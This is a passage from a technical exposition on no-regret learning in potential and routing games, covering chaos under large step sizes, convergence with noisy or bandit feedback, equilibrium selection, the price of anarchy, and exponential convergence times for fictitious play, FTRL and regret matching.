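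At *x* = 0.855 the odds of going north are about 5.9 to 1. The higher cost of the north road should make both drivers less likely to take it. The linear version at the same rate divides the odds by almost exactly 5.9, so both drivers take each road with probability ½ from the next round on. The exponential version divides them by 5.9², which reverses the odds to 1 to 5.9. If both drivers start with the same probability in this range, the linear version moves them close to ½ in one round, for instance from 0.3 to 0.49996.

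A large constant rate also leaves drivers on the cycle with regret that never vanishes. Each driver's cost averages 0.876 per round, while taking either road every time would have averaged 0.75, so the regret per round stays at 0.126.

### The cycle needs identical drivers

The theorem about the cycle covers only starts at which both drivers have the same probability. To see what happens otherwise, write *r* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *s* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) for the drivers' log-odds of going north. With step size 10, the exponential version becomes

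$$r^{+}=r-10\,(y-\tfrac12),\qquad s^{+}=s-10\,(x-\tfrac12).$$

Near a point of the cycle, a small change in *s* changes *y* by *y*(1 − *y*) times as much, and 0.145 × 0.855 is about 0.124. Small deviations *dr* and *ds* therefore turn into

$$dr^{+}=dr-1.24\,ds,\qquad ds^{+}=ds-1.24\,dr.$$

If the drivers deviate together, so that *dr* = *ds*, the deviation is multiplied by −0.24 in each round and dies out. If they deviate in opposite directions, it is multiplied by 2.24 and grows, so the drivers approach the cycle only if they are exactly alike.

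| Round | Both start at 0.30 | First driver, from 0.30 | Second driver, from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.164 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.053 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.107 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 0.145 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

A difference of 0.01 is enough to put the drivers on separate roads after six rounds. This happens from every interior start with *x* ≠ *y*. Subtracting the two update equations gives

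$$r^{+}-s^{+}=(r-s)+10\,(x-y),$$

so whichever driver is more inclined to go north becomes more so, relative to the other, in every round. The gap in log-odds could stop growing only if both probabilities went to 0 or both went to 1. That cannot happen, because a road that both drivers use costs more than the empty one and they both turn back. The gap therefore grows without limit, and play converges to a pure equilibrium.

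The step-size bound from the potential is exact for this game. A cycle between *x* and 1 − *x* requires the log-odds at *x* to equal (η/2)(*x* − ½). This equation has a solution other than the equilibrium at ½ only if η exceeds 8, which is 2/*L*.

Identical drivers can behave chaotically when the roads are unequal. Palaiopanos and colleagues let the south road cost 1.4 times as much per car as the north road and set ε = 1 − *e*⁻⁴⁰. The log-odds of two identical drivers then follow *r*⁺ = *r* − 24(*x* − ¾), and the mixed equilibrium is at *x* = ¾. After three rounds, drivers who start at 0.4 are at about 0.24, and drivers who start at 0.5 are at about 0.997. By continuity, some starting point between 0.4 and 0.5 returns exactly to itself after three rounds without being a rest point.

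Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length. Such a map also has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but always separate again. This is known as Li–Yorke chaos.

The path that starts at 0.5 briefly looks as if it has converged. The probability of going north is 0.998, 0.515, 0.997, 0.446 and 0.999 in the first five rounds, then 0.750 in the sixth, almost exactly the equilibrium. But deviations from that equilibrium grow by a factor of 3.5 per round, and by round 13 the probability has dropped to about 0.15.

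The chaos, too, depends on the drivers being identical. Their gap in log-odds grows by 24(*x* − *y*) in each round, so if they differ at all initially, they again end up on separate roads. Identical players are plausible in a simulation, where two copies of the same program that both start from the uniform strategy stay identical, but they are a poor model of two people who have driven different routes in the past.

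### Crowds of drivers

When the drivers are a large crowd, the cycles no longer depend on a coincidence. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, study a continuum of commuters on two roads whose costs are proportional to the traffic on them. If the whole crowd uses MWU, the share *x* on the first road follows

$$r^{+}=r-a\,(x-b),$$

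where *b* is the share at equilibrium, and *a* is the total traffic times the learning rate. Two identical drivers follow this same equation, with *a* = 10 and *b* = ½ on equal roads and *a* = 24 and *b* = ¾ on unequal ones.

Suppose half the commuters are slightly more inclined than the other half to take the first road. Both halves face the same costs because no single commuter affects the traffic. Their log-odds change by the same amount in every round, so the gap between them stays constant, and a small gap doesn't break the cycle. With two drivers, the gap grew because they faced different costs, each determined by the other driver's behavior.

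Near the equilibrium, MWU multiplies deviations by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), so the equilibrium is stable only if *ab*(1 − *b*) is below 2. Raising the total traffic has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a rate that converges on quiet roads can fail to converge when demand doubles. On equal roads, beyond a threshold, the crowd settles into a cycle of length two from almost every start. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that chaos eventually appears on unequal roads, and extends the results to more routes, polynomial costs, finite numbers of players, and users who differ from one another.

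Bielawski and colleagues show that the same happens with many other regularizers that are infinitely steep at the boundary. With one such regularizer and *b* = 0.61, they also found that a stable equilibrium can coexist in the same game with a cycle of length two or with chaotic motion. Play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it, but play from some other starting points never does. Showing that small deviations from equilibrium die out therefore doesn't prove convergence from every starting point.

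The average over time still converges to equilibrium in all of these cases. For MWU the proof takes one line. Adding up the update over *T* rounds gives

$$a\sum_{t<T}(x^t-b)=r^0-r^T.$$

The right side stays bounded because the costs drive commuters back whenever too many choose one road, so the average of *x* tends to *b*. But the average cost per commuter need not tend to its equilibrium value. On the cycle between 0.145 and 0.855, it is about 50 percent higher than at an even split.

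How players turn payoffs into probabilities matters as much for convergence as the step size. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) use a family of congestion games to compare three discrete processes that all approach the replicator dynamics when steps are small. A biological model of competition within a species converges whatever its parameters. When players imitate those who earn more, in proportion to the payoff difference, large steps can produce stability, instability or chaos, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Under exponential weights, play almost inevitably becomes chaotic as the step size grows.

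### When players see only outcomes

So far players have known the expected payoff of every action. In practice they see what the others did, which depends on chance. D'Andrea and colleagues, whose convergence theorem for coordination games allows constant rates, show that the potential can then fall on average. In their example, both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the potential. The first player learns much more slowly than the second and chooses A with probability just below ½, while the second chooses A with probability ¼. The second player should move towards B, since the first leans that way. But random outcomes move the second player's log-odds of A up and down by equal amounts, and below ½ an upward move changes the probability more than a downward one. If the first player's lean is slight enough, this effect outweighs the pull towards B, and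 the expected payoff falls on average, however small the rates.

Noise can also change where play ends up. With expected payoffs, two players who both start at 0.4 always end at (B, B) in this game. With random outcomes and a step size of 0.1, 17.8 percent of 500 simulated runs ended at (A, A). It is still unknown whether exponential weights with constant rates converge in every game with a common payoff, but D'Andrea has proved that they do for two players with two actions each.

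Shrinking steps solve the problem by averaging out the noise. In *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2017) show that exponential weights converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in generic potential games, where small changes to payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. The result assumes that each player has a noisy estimate of the payoff of every action, with errors that average zero given the past. Large errors must be rare enough that the probability of the squared error exceeding *z* falls at least as fast as 1/*z*^*q* for some *q* above 2. The step size in round *n* is proportional to 1/*n*^β, with β above 1/*q* and at most 1.

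As the steps shrink, the noise in many small updates cancels, and play follows the replicator dynamics more and more closely over any fixed stretch of continuous time. A generic game has finitely many rest points, and play then settles at one of them, as it does in continuous time. A further argument rules out rest points that are not equilibria. Requiring β to be at most 1 keeps the sum of the weights infinite. If the sum were finite, the updates could shrink too fast for play to reach an equilibrium.

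A player may know even less, only the payoff of the action taken. This is called bandit feedback. To estimate the payoffs of all actions, the player divides the payoff received by the probability of the chosen action and records 0 for every other action. If an action pays 2 and the player chooses it with probability 1/100, the estimate is 200 when the action is chosen and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies widely when the action is rarely chosen.

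A player can keep the estimates under control by exploring, which means choosing an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε. With a fixed ε, play converges to an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as ε gets smaller. To reach an exact equilibrium, the player must reduce exploration over time, slowly enough for the estimates to remain useful. With weights γₙ and exploration εₙ, the conditions are

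$$\frac{\gamma_n}{\varepsilon_n^2}\to0,\qquad \sum_n\frac{\gamma_n^2}{\varepsilon_n}<\infty,\qquad \frac{\varepsilon_n-\varepsilon_{n+1}}{\gamma_n}\to0.$$

The first two conditions limit the effect of rare, inflated estimates, and the third makes exploration change slowly compared with the pace of learning. I have taken the conditions from the poster by Cohen and colleagues. The conference paper has γₙ² in the third condition, which looks like a misprint, because no schedule of the form γₙ = *n*^−β and εₙ = *n*^−*e* could then satisfy both the second and third conditions. Their experiment used weights proportional to *n*^(−2/3) and exploration proportional to *n*^(−1/4), which satisfy all three of the poster's conditions.

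Under these conditions, exponential weights converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in generic potential games, even though no player knows the others' payoffs or sees their actions. The theorem does not cover games with a continuum of equilibria, such as the one with three drivers and two identical roads, because they are not generic.

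## Which equilibrium do the players reach, and how good is it?

In the coordination game, the players earn 2 each at (A, A), 1 each at (B, B), and 2/3 each at the mixed equilibrium. Learning almost never ends at the mixed equilibrium because of the shape of the potential around it. Which of the other two the players reach depends on where they start.

### Mixed equilibria are saddles

At an equilibrium where every player uses every action, the Hessian of the potential (its matrix of second derivatives) has only zeros on its diagonal, because the potential is linear in each player's own probabilities. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero. Unless the whole matrix is zero, it therefore has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The potential then curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the equilibrium is a saddle.

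In the coordination game the eigenvalues are 3 and −3. Under the replicator dynamics, a small deviation that moves both players towards the same action grows by a factor of *e* every 1.5 units of time, while one that moves them towards different actions shrinks at the same rate.

With more players, more directions can lead away from the saddle than towards it. In the game with three drivers and two identical roads, at 10 minutes per car, suppose that each driver goes north with probability ½. If their probabilities change by *a*, *b* and *c*, the expected potential, which drivers lower, becomes

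$$\Phi=45+20\,(ab+bc+ca).$$

The eigenvalues are 40, −20 and −20. Play returns to the mixed equilibrium only if all three drivers start with the same probability, and those starts form a single line through the cube of possible starts. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver spends 20 minutes on average. From almost every other start, two drivers end up on one road and one on the other, and the average falls to 16.7 minutes.

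Panageas and Piliouras prove that the starting points from which play converges to an unstable rest point have zero volume. Near a rest point with a growing direction, the points from which play stays nearby forever lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. Any path that converges to the rest point eventually enters this surface, so its starting point can be reached by running the dynamics backwards from the surface. Because the dynamics are smooth, the set of points reached this way also has zero volume. Even if the unstable rest points form a continuum, countably many neighbourhoods cover them, so the starting points lie in a countable union of sets of zero volume, which itself has zero volume.

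The argument leaves only equilibria where the Hessian, restricted to the actions in use, is zero. Each entry measures how much one randomizing player's choice changes another's comparison between two actions. If every entry is zero, no randomizing player's choice affects another's indifference, a property Kleinberg and colleagues call weak stability. When costs are random, with probability one only pure equilibria are weakly stable.

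### Equilibria that attract every nearby start

A stricter test is whether an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting close enough to it stays close and converges to it. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching to any other action, so strict equilibria are always pure.

In a potential game, only strict equilibria pass the test in continuous time. If some player has two equally good best replies at an equilibrium *x*\*, shifting a little probability from one to the other gives a nearby profile with the same potential. Play from that profile cannot converge to *x*\*. The potential never falls, so it would have to stay constant all the way, which under FTRL happens only while play stands still.

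A strict equilibrium is an isolated local maximum of the potential, because every small deviation from it lowers the potential in proportion to the probability moved.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extends the negative result to almost all finite games, with or without a potential: mixed equilibria are not asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL. The proof first rules out equilibria that use every action, because FTRL preserves volume in the space of scores, whereas an attracting point in the interior would have to shrink it. If an equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the same result applies to the smaller game without those actions. With a regularizer like entropy, play that starts in the smaller game stays there, and with one like the Euclidean norm, nearby play drops the unused actions in finite time. Earlier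 work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so in almost every finite game, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL exactly when it is strict.

The same equivalence holds for players who update in rounds and see only noisy payoffs, or only the payoff of the action they took. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, prove that an equilibrium is stable and attracting with probability as close to one as desired if and only if it is strict. They assume that any systematic error in the payoff estimates fades over time. Random errors need not fade, but the step sizes must shrink fast enough to limit their combined effect. The result cannot hold with certainty because an unlucky run of outcomes can push play away even from a strict equilibrium.

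Noise also moves players off a saddle. Two drivers who choose between two identical roads and both start at probability ½ are exactly at the saddle, and with exact payoffs they stay there. If they see only outcomes, each learns in every round that one road was faster, and their strategies start to move.

Play can still end at an equilibrium that fails this test. In the game with three drivers, no pure equilibrium is strict, because either of the two drivers who share a road could switch without being worse off. The six pure equilibria are corners of the cube of strategies, and six of the cube's edges join them into a closed loop. Along each of these edges, one driver randomizes while the other two take different roads. The potential reaches its minimum at every point of the loop and nowhere else. The loop attracts all nearby play, although no single point on it does. This is consistent with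 another theorem of Flokas and colleagues, which shows that under regularizers like entropy, every asymptotically stable set contains a pure profile.

### How many starts lead to the better equilibrium

The coordination game has two strict equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), and the paths that converge to the mixed equilibrium separate their basins of attraction. Along a path of the replicator dynamics, the ratio of *x*(1 − *x*)² to *y*(1 − *y*)² is constant, and on paths that reach the mixed equilibrium it must equal 1. Setting the two expressions equal and factoring gives

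$$(x-y)\,(x^2+xy+y^2-2x-2y+1)=0.$$

The paths that leave the mixed equilibrium lie on the line *x* = *y*. The other factor describes an arc from (0, 1) through (1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0), along which play approaches the mixed equilibrium. Play that starts in the interior reaches (A, A) from any point above the arc and (B, B) from any point below it.

Solving for *y* and integrating gives the area below the arc:

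$$\int_0^1 \frac{2-x-\sqrt{4x-3x^2}}{2}\,dx=\frac{18-2\sqrt3\,\pi}{27}\approx 0.264.$$

If we draw the starting probabilities uniformly at random, 73.6 percent of starts reach the better equilibrium and the rest reach the worse one. Each player then earns about 1.74 on average, out of a possible 2.

These shares are for the replicator dynamics with players who learn equally fast. Under the Euclidean regularizer, the deviations of *x* and *y* from 1/3 follow linear equations, and the boundary is the straight line *x* + *y* = 2/3.

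| Dynamics | Starts that reach (A, A) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, equal speeds | 73.6% | 1.74 |
| Euclidean FTRL, equal speeds | 77.8% | 1.78 |
| Replicator, one player far slower | about 66.7% | about 1.67 |

For example, play starting from *x* = 0.02 and *y* = 0.7 converges to (A, A) under the Euclidean regularizer and to (B, B) under the replicator dynamics. The second player initially chooses A often enough that the first player does better by choosing A too. Under the replicator dynamics, however, the first player's small probability of A grows so slowly that the second player's falls below 1/3 before the first player's rises above 1/3. If one player adapts far more slowly than the other, the faster player responds to the slower one's current strategy, so they reach (A, A) whenever the slower player's probability of A starts above 1/3.

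### Average quality against the worst case

Economists and computer scientists often measure the harm from uncoordinated play by the price of anarchy. For payoffs, this is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game, the worst equilibrium is the mixed one, so the ratio is 2 divided by 2/3, or 3. If the payoff for matching on A is *w* instead of 2, the ratio is *w* + 1 for any *w* of at least 1, so it grows without limit as *w* increases.

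Panageas and Piliouras propose an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin. It is 2/1.74, or about 1.15, in the coordination game, and it stays below 1.21 for every *w*. We can see why by enclosing the worse basin in a polygon. The mixed equilibrium is now at *x* = *y* = 1/(*w* + 1), and the boundary arc lies below the two straight lines that join it to the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). The area under those lines is 1/(*w* + 1), so at least a share *w*/(*w* + 1) of starts reaches (A, A). The average price is then at most

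$$\frac{w^2+w}{w^2+1},$$

which peaks at about 1.21 when *w* is near 2.4. The more there is to lose at (B, B), the fewer starts lead there.

The idea extends to a star network, in which a central player plays the coordination game with each neighbour. This game has a continuum of mixed equilibria, but the average price of anarchy stays below 1.42 no matter how many neighbours there are or how large *w* is.

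Both bounds depend on each player's payoff being equal to the potential. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each earns 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 4 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoffs whenever the other hunts stag does not change either hunter's incentives. Each hunter then earns 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, which is the coordination game with hare in the role of A.

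The basins are therefore the same, but now 73.6 percent of starts lead to the equilibrium that is worse for both hunters. They earn about 2.79 on average, out of a possible 5. If they start with equal probabilities on both choices, as MWU usually does, they always end up hunting hare, because hare pays 3 against a random partner and stag pays 2.5. Game theorists call such an equilibrium risk-dominant. Learning favours it because the potential is higher there, and the potential doesn't include the effect of each hunter's choice on the other's payoff.

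### What vanishing regret alone allows

MWU nearly always avoids mixed equilibria, but other no-regret rules can lead to outcomes worse than any Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a finite game, there are no-regret rules whose average play converges to it. The players follow a fixed schedule and switch to a fallback if someone departs from it, like the two who alternated between (A, A) and (B, B). Vanishing regret alone therefore guarantees nothing better than the worst coarse correlated equilibrium.

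In the coordination game, this outcome is no worse than the mixed equilibrium. If the other player chooses A with frequency *q*, always playing A earns 2*q* and always playing B earns 1 − *q*. The larger of the two is never below 2/3, which is the payoff at the mixed equilibrium. In larger games, a gap between the two appears.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, give an example with *n* drivers and *n* identical roads, where a driver's delay equals the number of cars on the road. At a pure equilibrium every driver has a road alone, since anyone sharing a road could move to an empty one. Suppose instead that 10,000 drivers are divided into 200 groups of 50, and the groups take turns crowding onto road 1, one group per round. The other drivers rotate over the remaining roads, each with a road alone in every round.

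A driver has a delay of 50 in one round out of 200 and a delay of 1 in the others, for an average of 0.25 + 0.995 = 1.245. A driver who always took the same road would have an average delay of about 51 on road 1 and 1.995 on any other road, where another car would be present 99.5 percent of the time. So no driver has any regret, even though 50 cars share road 1 in every round while 49 roads are empty.

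| Outcome with 10,000 drivers and roads | Average delay | Cars on the busiest road |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Every driver picks a road at random | 2.0 | about 6.7 |
| Rotating groups, no regret | 1.245 | 50 |

As *n* grows, the busiest road carries on the order of √*n* cars under the rotating schedule, but only on the order of log *n* / log log *n* at the worst Nash equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras prove that under the replicator dynamics the average price of anarchy for the busiest road is 1 in this game, so almost every starting point leads to one driver on each road. More generally, when identical drivers choose among roads whose delays are linear in traffic, the average price of anarchy is at most 3/2, and exactly 1 for almost every choice of delays.

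The rotating schedule is a worst case rather than a forecast, because 10,000 drivers would need a shared timetable to follow it. How bad it is also depends on the measure, since its average delay is lower than that of random choice, which is a Nash equilibrium. Blum and colleagues show that in congestion games with linear delays, the total delay under no-regret play is at most 2.5 times the optimum, the same bound as for Nash equilibria.

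No-regret play also comes closer to equilibrium when each driver is a small part of the traffic. Monnot and Piliouras study congestion games with a fixed number of routes, whose costs rise with traffic at rates bounded above and below. If each player controls at most a share ε of the flow, every coarse correlated equilibrium puts probability at least 1 − *O*(ε^{1/4}) on outcomes where nearly everyone has little to gain by switching. The theorem doesn't cover the game with 10,000 roads because the number of roads there grows with the number of drivers, so a single car still doubles the delay on the road it joins.

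## How long does convergence take?

FTRL gives a payoff from a thousand rounds ago the same weight as the latest one. Suppose that action A pays 1 and action B pays 0 for 1,000 rounds, after which the payoffs swap. A's total leads by 1,000 at the swap and the lead shrinks by 1 per round, so the player still prefers A until the totals are equal, 1,000 rounds later. Under MWU with step size 0.01, the odds of A at the swap are *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. With step size 0.001 they are only 2.7 to 1, but they still take 1,000 rounds to become even. Anagnostides and colleagues prove, in their paper on lower bounds, that every strictly convex regularizer that treats all actions alike ranks the probabilities in the order of the totals, so switching between such regularizers doesn't shorten the delay either.

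Projected gradient ascent does not keep running totals from earlier rounds. With step size 0.01, it moves 0.005 of probability from A to B in each round after the swap and gives A and B equal probability after 100 rounds.

In a game, the delays under FTRL can multiply. While one player is slow to change strategy, the other builds up a longer payoff history, which slows the next change further.

### A spiral of rising payoffs

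The effect is easiest to follow in fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949. Each player best-replies to the frequencies of the other players' past actions. With two players, this means choosing the action that would have earned the highest total payoff so far, so it is FTRL with an infinite step size. Monderer and Shapley proved that the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every finite potential game, but their proof does not bound how long this takes.

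Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which the time is enormous. In the smallest interesting one, both players receive the entry where the first player's row meets the second player's column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
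| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Play starts at row 4 and column 1, which pays 1. From there, only one player can gain by switching, and the gain is 1. The row player moves to row 1, then the column player moves to column 4, and the payoff rises by 1 with each move along a spiral to the cell that pays 7, the only Nash equilibrium.

| Payoff | Rounds | Length of stage |
|---|---|---|
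| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 7 |
| 4 | 11–37 | 27 |
| 5 | 38–173 | 136 |
| 6 | 174–989 | 816 |
| 7 | from 990 | – |

Each stage lasts longer than all the earlier ones together. When the players reach the payoff of 6, column 2 has a total of 815, because it has paid 5 in each of the last 163 rounds. Column 3 has a total of 0. It now pays 7 while column 2 pays 6, so it catches up by 1 per round and needs more than 800 rounds. In general, if *T*ₖ is the length of the stage with payoff *k*, then apart from a possible extra round for a tie,

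$$T_k=(k-1)\,(T_{k-1}+T_{k-2}).$$

Larger games of this kind add a frame of rows and columns around the spiral. By the same recursion, fictitious play needs about 4.6 million rounds to reach the equilibrium with six actions per player, and more than 100 billion with eight. For *n* actions, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 4ⁿ((*n*/2 − 2)!)⁴ for any tie-breaking rule. If the first profile is random, play starts at the beginning of the spiral with probability 1/*n*², so the expected time is at least the bound divided by *n*².

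This delay causes almost no regret. Over the first 989 rounds of the small game, each player earns 5,710, while the best fixed action would have earned 5,712. The average distribution of play is therefore very close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet for the last 816 of those rounds, the column player could have earned 1 more per round by switching to column 3.

### Players who mix

Regularized players do not switch actions abruptly as fictitious players do, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that the spiral slows them too. FTRL players usually start by choosing uniformly at random. Against a random partner, the rows and columns near the centre of the spiral have the highest average payoffs, so in the original game play would reach the highest payoff within a constant number of rounds. To prevent this, Anagnostides and colleagues add a row and a column with large negative payoffs.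 After one round of random play, these payoffs leave every action except the two at the start of the spiral with a large deficit.

Regularized players also keep some probability on trailing actions, which could let them take a short cut to the centre. Suppose that the total of action *a* trails the leader's by γ, and let *R* be the difference between the largest and smallest values of the regularizer. Moving all of *a*'s probability to the leading action would raise the expected total by γ*x*ₐ and the penalty by at most *R*/η. The player's strategy is already optimal, so the gain cannot exceed the cost:

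$$x_a\ \le\ \frac{R}{\eta\,\gamma}.$$

With *m* actions, *R* is ln *m* for the entropy regularizer and less than ½ for the Euclidean one. *R* is infinite for the regularizer −Σ ln *x*ₐ, so the proof as written does not cover it. However, the optimality condition for that regularizer directly gives *x*ₐ ≤ 1/(ηγ), which serves the same purpose.

The deficits of actions further along the spiral grow in proportion to the number of rounds *t*. If the step size is 1/*t*^α with α below 1, the bound on their probabilities therefore shrinks to zero. When a player hands over from one action to the next, the handover takes on the order of *t*^α rounds, whereas the other player needs on the order of *t* rounds to react. The stages stay in order, and play cannot skip any of them. Their lengths satisfy

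$$T_k+T_{k-1}\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{\ell=4}^{k-2}(\ell-2)\,T_\ell .$$

The inequality bounds two neighbouring stages together, because the next action may begin to catch up during the earlier one. If we group the stages in pairs, each pair lasts at least as long as a weighted sum of the earlier pairs, with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the lengths grow like a factorial. With *m* actions per player, FTRL therefore takes 2^{Ω(*m* log *m*)} rounds, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. In every round before that, some player could gain at least 1/(8*m*) by switching. With 21 actions, the bound exceeds 10¹⁵ rounds.

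The theorem holds for both constant (α = 0) and shrinking step sizes, and whether players move in turn or together. It also covers mirror descent with the entropy regularizer, which is the same rule as MWU. The payoffs in this game are large, but a version with payoffs between −1 and 1 needs only polynomially more actions, and convergence still takes time exponential in a power of the number of actions.

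### Many players

With *n* players, Anagnostides and colleagues show that fictitious play can take doubly exponential time, even if each player has only two actions. The action profiles are then the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and each edge is one player's switch. Their game uses what coding theorists call a snake, a path along the edges in which no corner is adjacent to an earlier one except the one just before it. All players receive the same payoff, which is the corner's position on the path, or 0 if the corner is off the path. At each corner of the path except the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the switch leads to the next corner.

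With three players, the path can run through (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and (0,1,1), with payoffs rising from 1 to 5. If tied players keep their current actions, fictitious play spends 1, 2, 6 and 22 rounds at the first four corners. A player may return to an action that earned something earlier, which shortens the wait, but stage *k* still lasts at least (*k* − 1)! rounds. A. A. Evdokimov proved in 1969 that some snakes visit a constant fraction *C* of all 2ⁿ corners, so fictitious play can need at least (*C*·2ⁿ)! rounds. It is unknown whether FTRL with small steps can be this slow, because it is much harder to hide the path from players who use mixed strategies.

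### A ceiling for lazy players

Anagnostides and colleagues derive an upper bound by having the players take turns. Each player runs a no-regret rule in the background and switches to the strategy it recommends only if doing so would earn the player at least ε more against the others' current strategies. Each switch raises the potential by at least ε, so the players can switch at most Φ/ε times, where Φ is the difference between the potential's highest and lowest values.

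Between two adoptions all the strategies stay fixed, and so do the payoffs. If some player could gain more than 2ε, a rule with vanishing regret must eventually recommend a strategy good enough to adopt. After *T* rounds, a misleading record can put the better strategy behind by at most a constant times *T*, and the new payoffs reduce this deficit by at least about ε per round. The wait is therefore at most *TP*/ε for some constant *P* that depends on the game. Each adoption multiplies the elapsed time by at most 1 + *P*/ε, so the players reach a 2ε-equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than 2ε, after at most

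$$\Big(1+\frac{P}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\Phi/\varepsilon}$$

times the length of an initial phase. Anagnostides and colleagues state this as exp(*O*(1/ε²)), but the exponent grows only like (1/ε) ln(1/ε). The guarantee also holds for no-regret rules that would otherwise never settle. The lower bound for FTRL applies to lazy players too, so some exponential dependence on a power of 1/ε is unavoidable.

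### Rules with shorter memories

Projected gradient ascent avoids the trap because a short step under this rule means that the player has little left to gain. Suppose the player moves from *x* to *x*⁺, the strategy closest to *x* + η*v*. For any other strategy *x*′, the geometry of projection gives

$$\langle v,x'-x^+\rangle\ \le\ \frac1\eta\,\langle x^+-x,\,x'-x^+\rangle\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2}{\eta}\,\|x^+-x\|,$$

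since two probability distributions are at most √2 apart. The other players' moves change the payoffs as well, but only in proportion to the length of their own steps. As under FTRL, a step size of at most 1/*L* limits the sum of the squared step lengths to 2ηΦ, so over *T* rounds at least one joint step is no longer than √(2ηΦ/*T*). Play thus visits an ε-equilibrium within on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

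The same holds for mirror descent with any smooth regularizer, meaning one whose slope changes at a bounded rate. Anagnostides and colleagues restate this result from earlier work. Entropy is not smooth because its slope becomes infinite at the boundary. So with the Euclidean regularizer, mirror descent is fast but FTRL can be exponentially slow, while with entropy the two algorithms are the same and can be slow.

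In the four-action spiral, projected gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves 0.05 of probability per round when the payoff difference is 1, so each of the six switches takes at most 20 rounds. It therefore reaches the equilibrium within 120 rounds, while fictitious play takes 989. With six actions, projected gradient ascent needs at most 200 rounds and fictitious play needs 4.6 million.

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has no step size. The player tracks a regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned so far than the player did. The player then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. A variant called regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero after every round. Poker programs have used it to compute strategies for very large zero-sum games.

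Because it resets negative regrets to zero, regret matching⁺ can respond much faster than regret matching when payoffs change. Suppose action A pays 1 more than action B for 1,000 rounds, then the two swap payoffs, and a player starts by choosing each with probability ½. Under regret matching, the regrets at the swap are ½ for A and −999.5 for B, so B's regret takes another 1,000 rounds to reach A's. Under regret matching⁺, the regrets at the swap are ½ and 0. One round later they are ½ and 1, so the player chooses B with probability 2/3, and after the next round the player stops choosing A.

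Whether regret matching converges to Nash equilibria in potential games had been an open question for two decades. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that the original rule can take *m*^{Ω(*m*)} rounds to get even roughly close to an equilibrium in a two-player game based on the same spiral. In a class of such games, the average distribution of play comes within ε of the coarse correlated equilibria after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but the strategies need exp(Ω(1/ε)) rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium.

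Regret matching⁺ needs only polynomially many. Suppose that a best reply would earn a player *g* more than the current strategy, and let *r* be the sum of the player's regrets after the update. The update then raises the player's payoff by at least *g*²/*r*. Because the rule has vanishing regret against any opponent, *r* is at most *m*√*T* after *T* rounds. If the players take turns and only those with more than ε to gain update, each round before the ε-equilibrium raises the potential by at least ε²/(*m*√*T*). The rise cannot exceed Φ in total, so

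$$T\ \le\ 1+\frac{(m\Phi)^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Vanishing regret controls the speed here, because each update moves further when the regrets grow more slowly. Multiplying all regrets by 1 − γ in every round keeps their sum below *m*/√γ and improves the bound to 1 + *m*Φ/(ε²√γ). With ten actions, a potential whose range is 1, and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about a million rounds. Halving the regrets every round (γ = 1/2) lowers it to about 1,400.

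When all players update at once, regret matching⁺ can overshoot while the regrets are small. This phase cannot last long, because the length of the regret vector grows whenever play is far from equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues obtain the 1/ε⁴ rate for simultaneous play if the players start with large enough regrets, and a weaker 1/ε⁸ rate if they start from zero.

### Drivers who see only their own route

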